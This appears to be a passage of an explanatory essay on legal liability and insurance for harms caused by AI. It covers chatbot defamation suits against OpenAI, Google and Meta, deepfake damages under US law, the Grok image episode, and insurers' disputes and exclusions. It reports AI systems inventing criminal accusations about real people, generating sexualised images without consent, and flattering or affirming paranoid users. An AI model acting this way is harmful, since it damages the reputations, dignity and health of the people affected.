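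The families may do better against Google. In August 2024 Google rehired Character.AI's two founders and reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the company's technology. The deal came six months after Sewell's death but two months before Garcia sued, so much of the value had left the company, or gone to its investors, before her case began. Conway's ruling let Garcia pursue Google for its alleged role in developing the technology. Gibbs Mura (2026), a law firm that represents families, says that a suit filed in August 2026 also names Google and both founders. The bankruptcy automatically halts lawsuits against Character.AI, but not those against Google or the founders.

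## False statements and sexual deepfakes made by AI

The families suing Character.AI and OpenAI blame chatbots that the victims chose to use. AI also injures people who never used it, like Maria, whom a search tool falsely described as an embezzler, and Anna, whose colleague turned her holiday photo into a sexual image. American law treats these two injuries differently. Maria has to prove that the company was at fault, and perhaps also that the false statement harmed her and by how much. Victims of leaked intimate images can claim a fixed $150,000 under federal law without proving any loss, and the Senate has voted to extend that right to victims of deepfakes.

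### How courts price a reputation

A person who wins a defamation case in an American court can recover the money the falsehood cost them, such as the value of a cancelled contract. They can also recover for humiliation, distress and damage to their reputation. Reputational damage is hard to prove, so if the accusation is serious, such as that the person committed a crime, the common law lets a jury presume the harm and choose a sum without evidence of it. Courts can award punitive damages as well.

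To protect free speech, the US Supreme Court has limited these awards. Public figures can win only if they prove actual malice, meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Private people need the same proof to get presumed or punitive damages if the statement is about a matter of public concern.

The rule is looser for private matters. In Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders (1985), a credit agency had wrongly told five subscribers that a building firm was bankrupt. The Supreme Court upheld an award of $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages, which is $10,000 per subscriber, and $300,000 in punitive damages. Maria's case looks much like this one, since a false answer about a bookkeeper mainly interests people who might hire her.

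When a falsehood has spread widely, lawyers sometimes start from the cost of correcting it when they estimate damages. Two Georgia election workers, Ruby Freeman and Shaye Moss, sued Rudy Giuliani for falsely accusing them of fraud. An expert witness estimated how often people had seen the accusations and calculated that reaching them with corrections would cost up to about $47 million. In 2023 the jury awarded them about $33 million for harm to their reputations, $40 million for distress and $75 million in punitive damages. If 12 people read a false claim that Maria was an embezzler, the same method would give her only $3, the cost of showing each of them five corrections at 5 cents a time, although a single lost client might have paid her thousands.

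English defamation law sets a threshold for claims and a rough ceiling on damages. Under the Defamation Act 2013, the statement must have caused, or be likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. For a business, that means serious financial loss. An individual who meets the threshold does not have to prove financial loss. The judge awards a single sum to cover the damage to reputation, the distress and the need to show the public that the accusation was false.

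The ceiling on libel damages in England comes from a comparison with awards for physical injuries. In 1995 the Court of Appeal cut Elton John's award against a newspaper from £350,000 to £75,000 and said that juries should hear what courts award for serious injuries, because it is hard to justify paying more for a damaged reputation than for paralysis. In Cairns v Modi (2012), the court put the ceiling at about £275,000, and inflation has raised it since. The case concerned a tweet accusing the cricketer Chris Cairns of match-fixing. Only about 65 people saw the tweet, but they followed cricket and could pass the story on, and the court upheld an award of £90,000.

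### Why Walters lost to OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts American radio shows about gun rights. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and the chatbot invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled the group's money. Riehl realised within 90 minutes that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

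Goldman (2025) reviews Cason's reasons in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, and he had seen repeated warnings. According to AEI, a think tank, ChatGPT had also told him that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, well before the lawsuit began.

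Walters also failed to prove fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and argued instead that releasing a chatbot known to invent facts was negligent. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, making developers liable for a chatbot's mistakes however careful they were. As a public figure, Walters also needed to prove actual malice, but he did not challenge testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing such errors.

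Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He admitted under questioning that the falsehood had not harmed him, which defeated any presumption that it had. Cason added that presumed and punitive damages would require actual malice because the accusation concerned a public matter. Walters had also never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which ruled out punitive damages under Georgia law.

Goldman thinks the case was so weak that other courts can learn little from it. He is right about the damages, since few claimants will admit that they lost nothing. Cason's point about strict liability will matter more, but it is less convincing as economics. If a chatbot is worth $1 billion a year to its users and causes $10 million in harm by defaming people, a developer that paid for all the harm would still stay in business. The danger is that juries might presume damages far above that amount.

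Walters would probably have lost in England too. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) writes that a claimant would struggle to show serious harm if the only person who read the statement did not believe it.

### The cases against Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has the evidence of loss that Walters lacked. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google's results that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. Wolf River blames AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results.

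The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that a customer of Wolf River, the business suing Google, ended a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive had assured them that the AI's claim was false. The blog, written mostly by law professors, describes this as a considerably stronger case than earlier ones, partly because Wolf River does not seem to be a public figure.

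Wolf River's estimate of its total loss is less solid. In March 2025 it told Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024. By June it estimated damages at $110 million to $210 million. The $24.7 million equals about 165 contracts of $150,000 each if it is lost sales, or more than 800 if it is lost profit and Wolf River has a 20% profit margin. Google will look for other explanations, such as higher interest rates, and the customers who left without giving a reason will be the hardest losses to attribute to Google. Wolf River is also claiming presumed damages, which would not depend on counting those customers. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court.

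Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He dropped the case after the two sides settled, as Claims Journal (2026) reports, and he agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. They did not disclose any payment.

Starbuck then sued Google over 22 statements, including false claims that he had been accused of rape and convicted of assault. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Google had argued that Tennessee law applied and that Tennessee, unlike Delaware, does not let courts presume damages. The judge saw no need to choose between the two states' laws, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as proof of damage and Starbuck had described his fear that someone would attack him or his family over crimes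 he never committed. A claimant who can't show financial loss may therefore still have a case in a state that requires proof of harm.

James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges in a similar Illinois case that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A federal judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026, and he filed an amended complaint in October. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) notes that the complaint's first page puts the claim at no less than $2.5 million, while a later paragraph asks for "$250.000.000", apparently meaning $250 million. A claim for a hospital bill would be unlikely to contain a hundredfold discrepancy, because the bill states the amount.

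### Whether a warning is enough

OpenAI and Google both warn users that their AI can make mistakes. Goldman points out that if such warnings defeat liability, there is no point in bringing these cases. Companies would also have little legal reason to reduce errors, because a line of small print costs almost nothing.

Judges have not gone that far. Cason relied on the warnings, but Riehl had other reasons to doubt what he read. Adams declined to consider Google's warnings before seeing evidence of which users had received them. The judge in Keene's case treated the same question as a disputed fact.

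A Munich court was more definite in May 2026, when it ordered Google to stop linking several companies to fraud in its AI Overviews. Google had argued that users could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Connor, who covered the ruling for Deutsche Welle, the judges replied that the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. Google said it would appeal. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* adds that a similar answer had appeared even after the companies formally warned Google. The order was a preliminary injunction, so the court did not put a value on the harm to the companies' reputations.

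A warning makes some readers more careful, but it would not have helped Maria, because her prospective client could call another bookkeeper more easily than find out whether the answer was true. Tedone also expects readers to take warnings less seriously as AI becomes more accurate and more widely trusted.

American companies may also invoke Section 230, but Volokh and Bambauer explain in *Can AI Libel You?* why its protection from liability for users' posts does not extend to what an AI system itself generates.

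Complaints from victims may matter more than warnings to users. Starbuck says he alerted Google in 2023 and wrote to its legal department twice in the summer of 2025. Keene says Google apologised to him privately, yet false statements kept appearing for more than a year. A company that keeps publishing an accusation after learning it is false starts to look reckless, which a public figure has to prove. Google therefore has good reason to fix the errors people report, but much less reason to search for unreported ones like the error about Maria.

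### Counting the readers

When a chatbot makes a false statement about someone, the victim usually can't tell how many people have read it, because the chatbot answers each person separately and may word the answer differently each time. The best evidence is in the chatbot company's records. A newspaper, by contrast, knows roughly how many copies it sold, and everyone who bought one saw the same words.

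Starbuck's lawyers claim that Google's AI gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users, a figure he says came from the AI's own output. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a chatbot he accused of constantly making things up. Adams let the figure stand because a claim at this stage only has to be possible. The figure is still poor evidence, because chatbots do not normally have access to records of other people's conversations and they readily invent exact numbers. Adams acknowledged that Starbuck might later find it hard to prove who had read the statements.

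If a company stores its answers, it can search them for the victim's name. If it stores only the questions, an expert would have to estimate how many people saw the falsehood. Suppose that 400 people searched for Maria's name in a year. The expert puts the same question to a saved copy of the model 1,000 times, and 150 of the answers mention embezzlement. That suggests about 60 readers:

400 searches × 150/1,000 = 60 readers

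The number of readers is still a poor measure of her loss. If 20 of the 400 people were thinking of hiring her, about three of those 20 saw the accusation. At $6,000 per client, she lost up to $18,000. A newspaper story might reach 100,000 people, but hardly any of them would ever need a bookkeeper. People who look up a private person by name usually have a reason, so an accusation can do a lot of damage even if few people read it.

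The estimate also depends on the company having kept its logs and the old version of the model. If logs can increase the damages a company owes, it has a reason to delete them early, unless judges assume a large audience when the records are missing. But keeping everything puts privacy at risk, because the logs contain other people's private conversations. In The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed, over OpenAI's privacy objections. Logs like those could show how often a falsehood appeared, but not whether a reader was one of Maria's prospective clients.

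She would also have to sue for libel within one year in England and many American states, and she may not hear of the accusation in that time.

The same records could help a court set the multiplier that Polinsky and Shavell propose for harms that mostly go unclaimed. A company could estimate how many people its chatbot has defamed by checking a sample of its answers about named people. It has little reason to do so voluntarily, since anyone suing it could use the result.

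### A fixed sum for intimate images

In 2022 Congress gave people the right to sue anyone who shares an intimate image of them while knowing that they did not consent, or recklessly disregarding whether they did. Under the law, 15 U.S.C. § 6851, a victim can recover either actual damages or $150,000, plus legal fees. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, a woman alleges that someone obtained a private video she had sent to a partner and disclosed it on Facebook. She has given up any claim to actual damages and is asking for the $150,000. A similar concession helped defeat Walters's case, but the 2022 law expressly allows a claim like hers.

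Congress wrote that law for real images. The DEFIANCE Act would extend it to realistic fakes, which hundreds of apps can now make, according to the findings in U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025). Under the bill, as summarised in Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), victims could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared the image, asked for and received it, or kept it to share. They would have ten years to sue and could use a pseudonym. They could recover $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and courts could add punitive damages.

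The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act unanimously on 13 January 2026, but the House had still not voted on it by early December. As Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, supporters will have to start again if the House does not act before this Congress ends.

| | False statement | Sexual deepfake under the DEFIANCE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The wrong | Publishing a damaging falsehood | Making or sharing the image without consent |
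| A label or warning | May defeat the claim | No defence |
| Fault | Usually negligence, or actual malice for public figures | Knowing of the lack of consent, or recklessly ignoring it |
| Proof of loss | Often necessary | Unnecessary |
| Amount | Up to the jury | $150,000 or $250,000, or actual damages |

The laws treat labels differently because they protect different things. Defamation law protects what other people believe about Maria, so an answer that nobody believes does her little harm. But even if all of Anna's colleagues know that the picture is fake, it still humiliates her, because her former colleague used her body for other people's entertainment without asking.

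With a fixed sum, Anna also avoids much of the trial. To recover for distress in the ordinary way, she would have to describe it to a jury, and the defence could ask for her therapy records. The harm can be serious and long-lasting. *Heinrich Advances Legislation to Combat Nonconsensual Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, from Senator Heinrich's office, mentions the worry that family, friends or employers will find the images years later. But the $150,000 figure isn't based on a measurement of that harm, and a victim who never learns of an image could hardly have suffered that much distress from it.

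The number of people who share the picture can greatly change the total. If ten of Anna's colleagues forwarded it and she sued each of them under the DEFIANCE Act, she could ask for $1.5 million in total. If only her former colleague had posted it, to the same number of viewers, she could ask him for $150,000, which may still be more than he can pay.

### When one tool makes millions of images

Around New Year 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to remove the clothes from women in photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act during the uproar over the images, as Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) reported.

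Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI, Grok's developer, in New York that January over sexual images of her. Another woman filed a proposed class action in California the same month. St. Clair's lawyers argued that Grok was unreasonably dangerous as designed, much as Kaley's lawyers blamed the design of Instagram. Such a claim targets the company rather than the users who typed the requests, but it has no fixed damages, so a jury would have to value the harm.

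If the $150,000 did apply to the company, the total would depend on what counted as a violation. The numbers of people in this table are invented.

| What counts | Number | Total at $150,000 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every image | 3 million | $450 billion |
| Every person shown | 100,000 | $15 billion |
| Every person who sues and wins | 1,000 | $150 million |

The first total is too high even by its own method of counting, because many of the images showed people in underwear or swimwear and probably would not meet the legal definition of an intimate image. But the choice between counting images and counting people also matters for individuals. Paris Hilton says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). For 100,000 images, damages of $150,000 per image would total $15 billion, while a single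 payment of $150,000 would come to $1.50 per image. Legislators can specify in the law which to count, as a separate bill before the U.S. Congress (2025) does by setting damages of $150,000 for each intimate image captured of a person.

It is also unclear whether the company would be liable at all. The DEFIANCE Act mainly targets the people who create and distribute the images, and platforms may still claim immunity under Section 230, as AlgeriaTech notes. That defence is stronger for a website that only hosts a picture than for a company whose own model made it. The company could still argue that it did not know whether a particular woman had consented, but after thousands of complaints a jury might well find that ignorance reckless.

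Damages of $150,000 are probably far too high for the average image, since many images never leave the user's phone, but they work quite well to stop companies from offering the feature. A developer can easily block requests to undress a recognisable person, and users lose almost nothing of value apart from the occasional harmless request that the filter blocks by mistake.

Awarding the same sum for false statements would be a bad rule. No developer knows how to build a chatbot that never gets a fact about a person wrong. If each false accusation cost the developer $150,000, the safest response would be to make the chatbot refuse all questions about named people, including useful ones about a surgeon's record or a politician's votes.

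A total in the billions could also be more than the company can pay, and a judge might throw it out, as one did with the $228 million award against BNSF. A smaller payment for each person shown, with larger awards for those who can prove serious harm, would be easier to insure and more likely to reach the victims.

### Criminal penalties, takedowns and bans

Criminal law can deter people who could never pay damages. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image without consent, including one made by AI. Social media companies and similar websites must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's request, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*. Quick removal limits the harm from a picture that is still spreading, but it would do less for Anna, because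 half the hospital could see the picture in a group chat before she found out about it.

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos into sexual images. The Act's fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator can therefore act against an app without waiting for a victim to sue or putting a value on the harm each picture did to the person in it.

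## What insurers exclude, what they cover and how they could set a premium

If Daniel sues the company behind his chatbot, the company will probably first check whether its general liability policy, the standard American business policy for injury to others, covers the claim. Coverage A of this policy pays for bodily injury and property damage that result from an accident. Coverage B pays for a list of other wrongs, including libel and some invasions of privacy.

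The insurer promises to pay for both damages and the company's defence. The duty to defend is broader than the duty to pay damages, as the Illinois tanning salon case shows. In California, it applies if the complaint, or anything else the insurer knows, suggests a claim that the policy might cover, according to the Delaware Superior Court's *Corrected Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026).

### Whether mental illness is a bodily injury

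The standard policy defines bodily injury as "bodily injury, sickness or disease sustained by a person", including any death that results. Henson finds that most American courts read this as physical harm only. Connecticut's Supreme Court said that counting purely emotional harm as bodily injury would come close to defining the term by its opposite. New York's highest court disagreed in Lavanant v. General Accident (1992) and held that distress alone can count. The wording gives the New York reading some support, because most people would call psychosis a sickness. An insurer would answer that "bodily" also modifies "sickness" and "disease".

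Some courts take a middle position and accept mental harm that comes with physical symptoms. Ryan, Vance and Boley (2025), in *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims*, think a company has a stronger case for cover if the user had insomnia, weight loss or panic attacks, or needed professional treatment. Daniel stopped sleeping and spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward, so the company would have a reasonable argument for cover in those states.

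| Harm | Is it a bodily injury? |
| --- | --- |
| Suicide or self-harm | Probably |
| Psychosis with insomnia and hospital treatment | Depends on the state |
| Distress without physical symptoms | Usually not |
| A damaged reputation | No |

Henson is more pessimistic about the top row. She expects virtually all of these injuries to fall outside general liability policies, because some courts treat a physical injury caused by distress as part of the distress. Ryan and colleagues expect much less debate about suicide and self-harm. They are probably right, since the definition mentions death and a self-inflicted wound is plainly physical.

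The company wants to play down how ill Daniel was in front of the jury, but medical records that show physical symptoms would help it in a dispute with its insurer.

### Whether there was an accident

Coverage A also requires an "occurrence", which the policy defines as an accident, including repeated exposure to the same harmful conditions. Two months of nightly conversations could count as repeated exposure, but a court would still have to find that they were an accident. Henson reports that courts disagree about deliberate acts with unintended results. Some hold that a deliberate act is never an accident, while others ask whether the policyholder intended the harm.

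In the leading dispute, Meta asked its insurers to pay for its defence in the social media cases. At the time, it faced about 3,400 complaints on behalf of children, 1,700 from school districts and local governments, and others from 43 states. At $200,000 each, defending the children's cases alone would cost $680 million. The insurers included Hartford, which had covered "The Face Book, Inc." from 2004 to 2007. A general liability policy usually covers injuries that happen during the policy period, even if the victim sues many years later, so an insurer can receive claims over a product that hardly existed when the insurer set the premium.

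The insurers mostly refused to pay, though they agreed to defend some of the children's cases while reserving the right to withdraw. Hartford went to court in Delaware, where Meta is incorporated. On 27 February 2026, Judge Sheldon Rennie ruled under California law that the insurers owed Meta no defence.

According to *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* (Malone and O'Neill, 2026), Rennie asked whether the complaints alleged anything other than strictly deliberate conduct. He concluded that they did not, because to keep people on its apps, Meta had chosen every feature the children and states complained about. Some of the complaints accused Meta of negligence, but Rennie looked at the conduct they described rather than the legal label. He relied partly on cases about drug companies that had flooded the market with opioids, where courts held that addiction was a foreseeable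 result of deliberate sales decisions.

Rennie then asked whether some unexpected and independent event had caused the harm. Meta pointed to its users' posts, which it had not written, but Rennie replied that the platforms existed to get people to look at those posts. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid for Insurance in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2026) quotes his view that the complaints described something other than "mere fortuity".

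On 6 March, Meta asked Rennie to reconsider. Later that month, the jury in Kaley's case found Meta negligent, and Meta argued that the verdict supported its request. Rennie refused in May. Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026) gives two reasons. The duty to defend depends on what the complaints allege and what the insurers knew when Meta first asked for help, so a later verdict does not affect it. And under California law a company can be negligent without having had an accident in the insurance sense.

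Meta appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 11 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026). If Meta loses, Chubb, another of its insurers, will continue its claim to recover the defence costs it has already paid. Hartford and Chubb did not ask Rennie to decide whether they would have to pay damages. But the duty to defend is broader than the duty to pay damages, so an insurer that does not have to defend a case will rarely have to pay damages in it.

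### The case for covering deliberate designs

Malone and O'Neill, who work at a law firm that represents policyholders, object that companies design all their products deliberately. If a ladder maker deliberately chooses a thinner rung to save money and the rung snaps, the fall is still an accident, and insurers have long paid claims like that. Malone and O'Neill warn that Rennie's reasoning could let an insurer refuse to cover an unintended injury just because it followed from a business decision.

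The best argument for the ruling is that Instagram and the other apps Kaley used for up to 16 hours a day were working as their makers intended, unlike a ladder that breaks. But this proves less than Rennie needed, because a company can want people to use its product for hours without expecting them to become ill.

The structure of the policy also favours Meta. General liability policies separately exclude injuries that the policyholder expected or intended. As Henson explains, this exclusion normally depends on whether the company intended the damage, and a warning that damage might follow is not enough. If a deliberate decision were enough to rule out an accident, insurers would hardly ever need the exclusion, and courts usually try to give every clause in a contract some use.

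A chatbot company could have a stronger argument than Meta that harm came from an unexpected event, because its staff don't write the replies and often can't predict them. If an update made the chatbot agree with paranoid users even though the company had tested it to prevent this, that would look much more like an unexpected event. Ryan and colleagues think that most harm from the major chatbots would count as accidental, partly because their makers train them with extensive safeguards. They see more risk for companies that use someone else's model to build products for vulnerable people and try to maximise the time users spend on them.

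This argument gets weaker with time. Henson notes that companies may now be on notice of some harms, and after several years of lawsuits over suicide and delusion, a developer will find it harder to claim that another such harm was unexpected.

The wording of Daniel's complaint also affects whether insurance will pay. Recamara (2026), in *Meta's insurers already won't defend it*, points out that suing over deliberate design helps claimants get around Section 230 but gives insurers a reason to refuse cover. Punitive damages create a similar problem. To win them in California, Daniel would have to show malice, oppression or fraud, so his lawyer would want to allege that the company made its chatbot flattering on purpose. But California does not let insurers pay punitive damages, and alleging deliberate harm could also cost Daniel the insurance money for his ordinary damages. This hardly matters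 if he sues Meta, which can pay the damages itself, but insurance might be most of what he could collect from a company like Character.AI, and in that case he would do better to allege carelessness.

### Google's dispute

Google is also fighting its insurers over the social media cases, but in California. In March 2026 a Travelers company dropped its Delaware suit against Google, while units of the insurer AIG continued theirs and Google pursued its own case in California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Travelers Dismisses Insurance Suit Over YouTube Addiction Claims* (2026). Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight* reported on 1 October that Google had won its request to have a California state court hear the dispute. The judge who ruled against Meta will therefore not hear it.

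Meta had also tried to move its case. It failed because Hartford had sued nearly two months before Meta filed anything in California, and Rennie required Meta to show that a Delaware case would cause it "overwhelming hardship".

Rennie was already applying California law, so the move does not necessarily give Google more favourable law, but a California judge is free to read the state's cases differently. California courts must also pause a dispute over cover if resolving it would decide facts that matter in the main lawsuits, such as what the company intended. Rennie thought he could avoid this by looking only at what the complaints alleged. If a California judge disagrees, Google's insurers may have to wait years for a ruling on cover.

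### Defamation and privacy

Coverage B suits Maria's claim better than Coverage A because it requires neither a bodily injury nor an accident. It covers particular wrongs, including publishing material that libels a person.

The company that runs the AI search tool may still have no cover, because the standard policy excludes most Coverage B claims against businesses that provide internet search, content or services. Insurers expect these companies to buy a separate media policy. A recruitment agency that copied the false answer into a report on Maria would be in a better position, because publishing is not its business.

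Coverage B also excludes statements that the policyholder knew were false. After Maria complains, an insurer could argue that the company knew, so the company has another reason to correct the error quickly.

Anna's case fits less well. Coverage B includes publishing material that violates someone's privacy, the wording that protected the tanning salon in Illinois. But her former colleague published the picture, and the company behind the app only made it. The company might also be excluded as an internet business.

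Other business policies often leave the same gaps. Professional liability policies, also called errors and omissions policies, cover mistakes in providing a service, but they usually exclude bodily injury because general liability policies are supposed to cover it. Henson adds that professional liability policies do not ordinarily cover distress on its own either. Cyber policies mostly cover data breaches and hacking.

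Harm from a therapy chatbot could go uncovered by both general and professional liability insurance. General liability policies often exclude professional services such as medical care, and Ryan and colleagues cite a 2018 ruling that suggests a machine's failure can count as a professional service. If a user killed himself, the general insurer could refuse the claim because the chatbot was giving therapy, and the professional insurer could refuse it because a death is a bodily injury.

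### The generative-AI exclusions

Until recently, few of these policies mentioned AI. A company might have had silent AI cover, meaning its policy neither included nor excluded AI losses by name. In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms that most American general liability insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions. Jergler (2026) gives Verisk's description of them in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

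| Form | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, libel and privacy claims |
| CG 40 48 | Libel and privacy claims and the rest of Coverage B only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work |

CG 40 47 would leave the company behind Daniel's chatbot without cover, even if a court accepted that he had suffered a bodily injury by accident. Under CG 40 48, the company could still argue for cover under Coverage A. The recruitment agency that repeated the lie about Maria would lose its cover under either form.

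It is unclear how many policies now contain these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them, and she thinks insurers will probably go on to adopt them. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. The insurer may add the exclusion to every policy, or only to those of customers whose use of AI it considers risky.

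Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. Henson quotes a Berkley exclusion, for policies that cover directors and professional services, that applies to any breach of duty involving the creation, use, detection or containment of AI. Read literally, it could apply to a company that failed to notice someone else's deepfake.

The Verisk forms are narrower because they mention only generative AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the definition in CG 40 47 covers a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. A chatbot clearly qualifies, but the system that chose posts for Kaley's Instagram feed probably doesn't, since it ranked material that other people had made. Grace's interview tool is harder to classify because it produced a rating and perhaps a sentence explaining it.

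Insurers and policyholders will also dispute what "arising out of" means. Many American courts require only a loose causal connection, but courts also tend to resolve doubts about an exclusion in the policyholder's favour. Suppose a pharmacy uses a chatbot to draft a leaflet, a pharmacist checks it and misses an error, and a patient takes too many pills. The insurer will say the injury arose out of generative AI, while the pharmacy will say it arose out of a careless check, which the policy has always covered. As more employees use AI to draft ordinary documents, a broad reading would remove cover for many ordinary mistakes.

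### What the new AI policies cover

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 pairs, three people independently judged from public material whether the insurer said it covered the threat, said it excluded it, left the matter unclear or took no visible position. They settled disagreements by discussion, and if doubt remained they chose the more cautious answer.

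| Public position | Pairs | Share of the 461 with any position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| None | 969 | not counted |

Leung and colleagues counted an AI threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it. About half of the 55 threats met that test, a result they call an upper bound. They did not examine the contracts that customers signed, and had no data on claims. They also counted every threat equally, though ten concern add-on skills for AI agents and many of the others are forms of hacking, so the result does not show that insurers cover half of AI risk.

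A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 reported incidents. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model gradually becomes less accurate as the world changes, but the researchers found no incidents of it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent problem, but only three products covered it.

For the harms in Daniel's, Maria's and Anna's cases, the study's main limitation is its list of threats, which includes false answers and bias but not distress, self-harm or defamation. The study can therefore show that insurers advertise cover for a chatbot's mistakes, but not whether they would pay someone who became ill because of one.

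Cover for discrimination is the easiest to find. Leung and colleagues count five products that cover bias and name Chaucer and Beazley as insurers visible in this market. An employer like Grace's bank may also have employment practices insurance, which covers discrimination claims by staff. These policies often do not mention AI, and insurers have started to ask for evidence that employers check their tools for bias.

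Cover for reputational harm is less certain. Several insurers, including Armilla and the start-up AIUC, advertise cover for hallucinations, which are answers that a model makes up. The conviction that a model invented for Maria was a hallucination, but a policy might pay only for a customer's financial loss and exclude libel. Coalition's deepfake cover pays for the policyholder's response when someone impersonates its business, so it would not help Anna.

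Psychological harm is the largest gap in coverage. Henson found no AI policy that clearly covered it, and one insurer told her privately that its policy probably would not. The products she examined mainly cover economic loss from AI that malfunctions. Munich Re's aiSure, for example, backs a developer's promise to its customers that a model will perform as well as advertised. A chatbot that keeps Daniel talking every night might still perform as advertised.

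### Whether these harms are insurable

The economist Baruch Berliner proposed a set of tests in 1982 for whether a risk is insurable, and Leung and colleagues reduce them to six. These tests give mixed results for a chatbot that makes some of its users ill.

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The loss happens by chance | Disputed, as in Meta's case |
| The insurer can estimate its likelihood and size | Poorly, with no verdicts and mostly private settlements |
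| Losses are independent of each other | Mostly, until a bad update |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Only if the policy sets one |
| Buyer and insurer can agree on a price | Unclear |
| The policyholder does not cause the loss on purpose or take less care | Depends on the safeguards and on how well the insurer can check them |

Leung and colleagues rate hallucination as passing all six tests. That seems right for one false answer about one person, but it is too generous if hundreds of businesses use the same model and it starts inventing people's criminal records for all of them.

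Henson argues that insurers should sell a dedicated policy for harm from algorithms. It would define injury broadly enough to include mental harm, suicide and violence by users against other people. It would also define an occurrence broadly and contain only narrow exclusions. A common objection is that emotional harm is too hard to define, verify and limit. Henson replies that insurers have always covered uncertain risks. They charge more, buy insurance of their own, or divide a large risk among many firms, as Lloyd's of London does.

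This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty about one claim. But Henson leaves the design and pricing of the cover to insurers and sets no limit on payments for emotional harm. An insurer would probably want several limits. It could require a psychiatrist's diagnosis, pay no more than $50,000 for distress without one, and cap the total it pays under a policy each year. The first two limits would exclude most users who were miserable for a month, though these users rarely sue.

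Henson also suggests parametric insurance, which pays out when a measurement, such as wind speed or river height, passes an agreed level. Nobody would have to prove how ill anyone was. But a suitable measurement is hard to find. An insurer could count messages that a chatbot's software flags as signs of psychosis, but the insured company runs the software and could change what it flags. The insurer would also pay the company according to the count, which might be high in a year with few lawsuits or low in a year with many.

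### A worked premium

Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users, and each year two of them bring valid claims for serious psychological harm. Each claim leads to an average payout of $500,000 and costs $200,000 to defend. These figures are assumptions because no insurer has published any for such claims.

2 × ($500,000 + $200,000) = $1.4 million a year

That is $1.40 per user. If the insurer's expenses and profit take up 35 percent of the premium, it has to charge about $2.15 million, before any extra margin for uncertainty.

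The next table changes the claim rate and the payout tenfold in each direction and keeps the defence cost at $200,000.

| Valid claims a year | $50,000 payout | $500,000 payout | $5 million payout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 (one every five years) | $50,000 | $140,000 | $1.04 million |
| 2 | $500,000 | $1.4 million | $10.4 million |
| 20 | $5 million | $14 million | $104 million |

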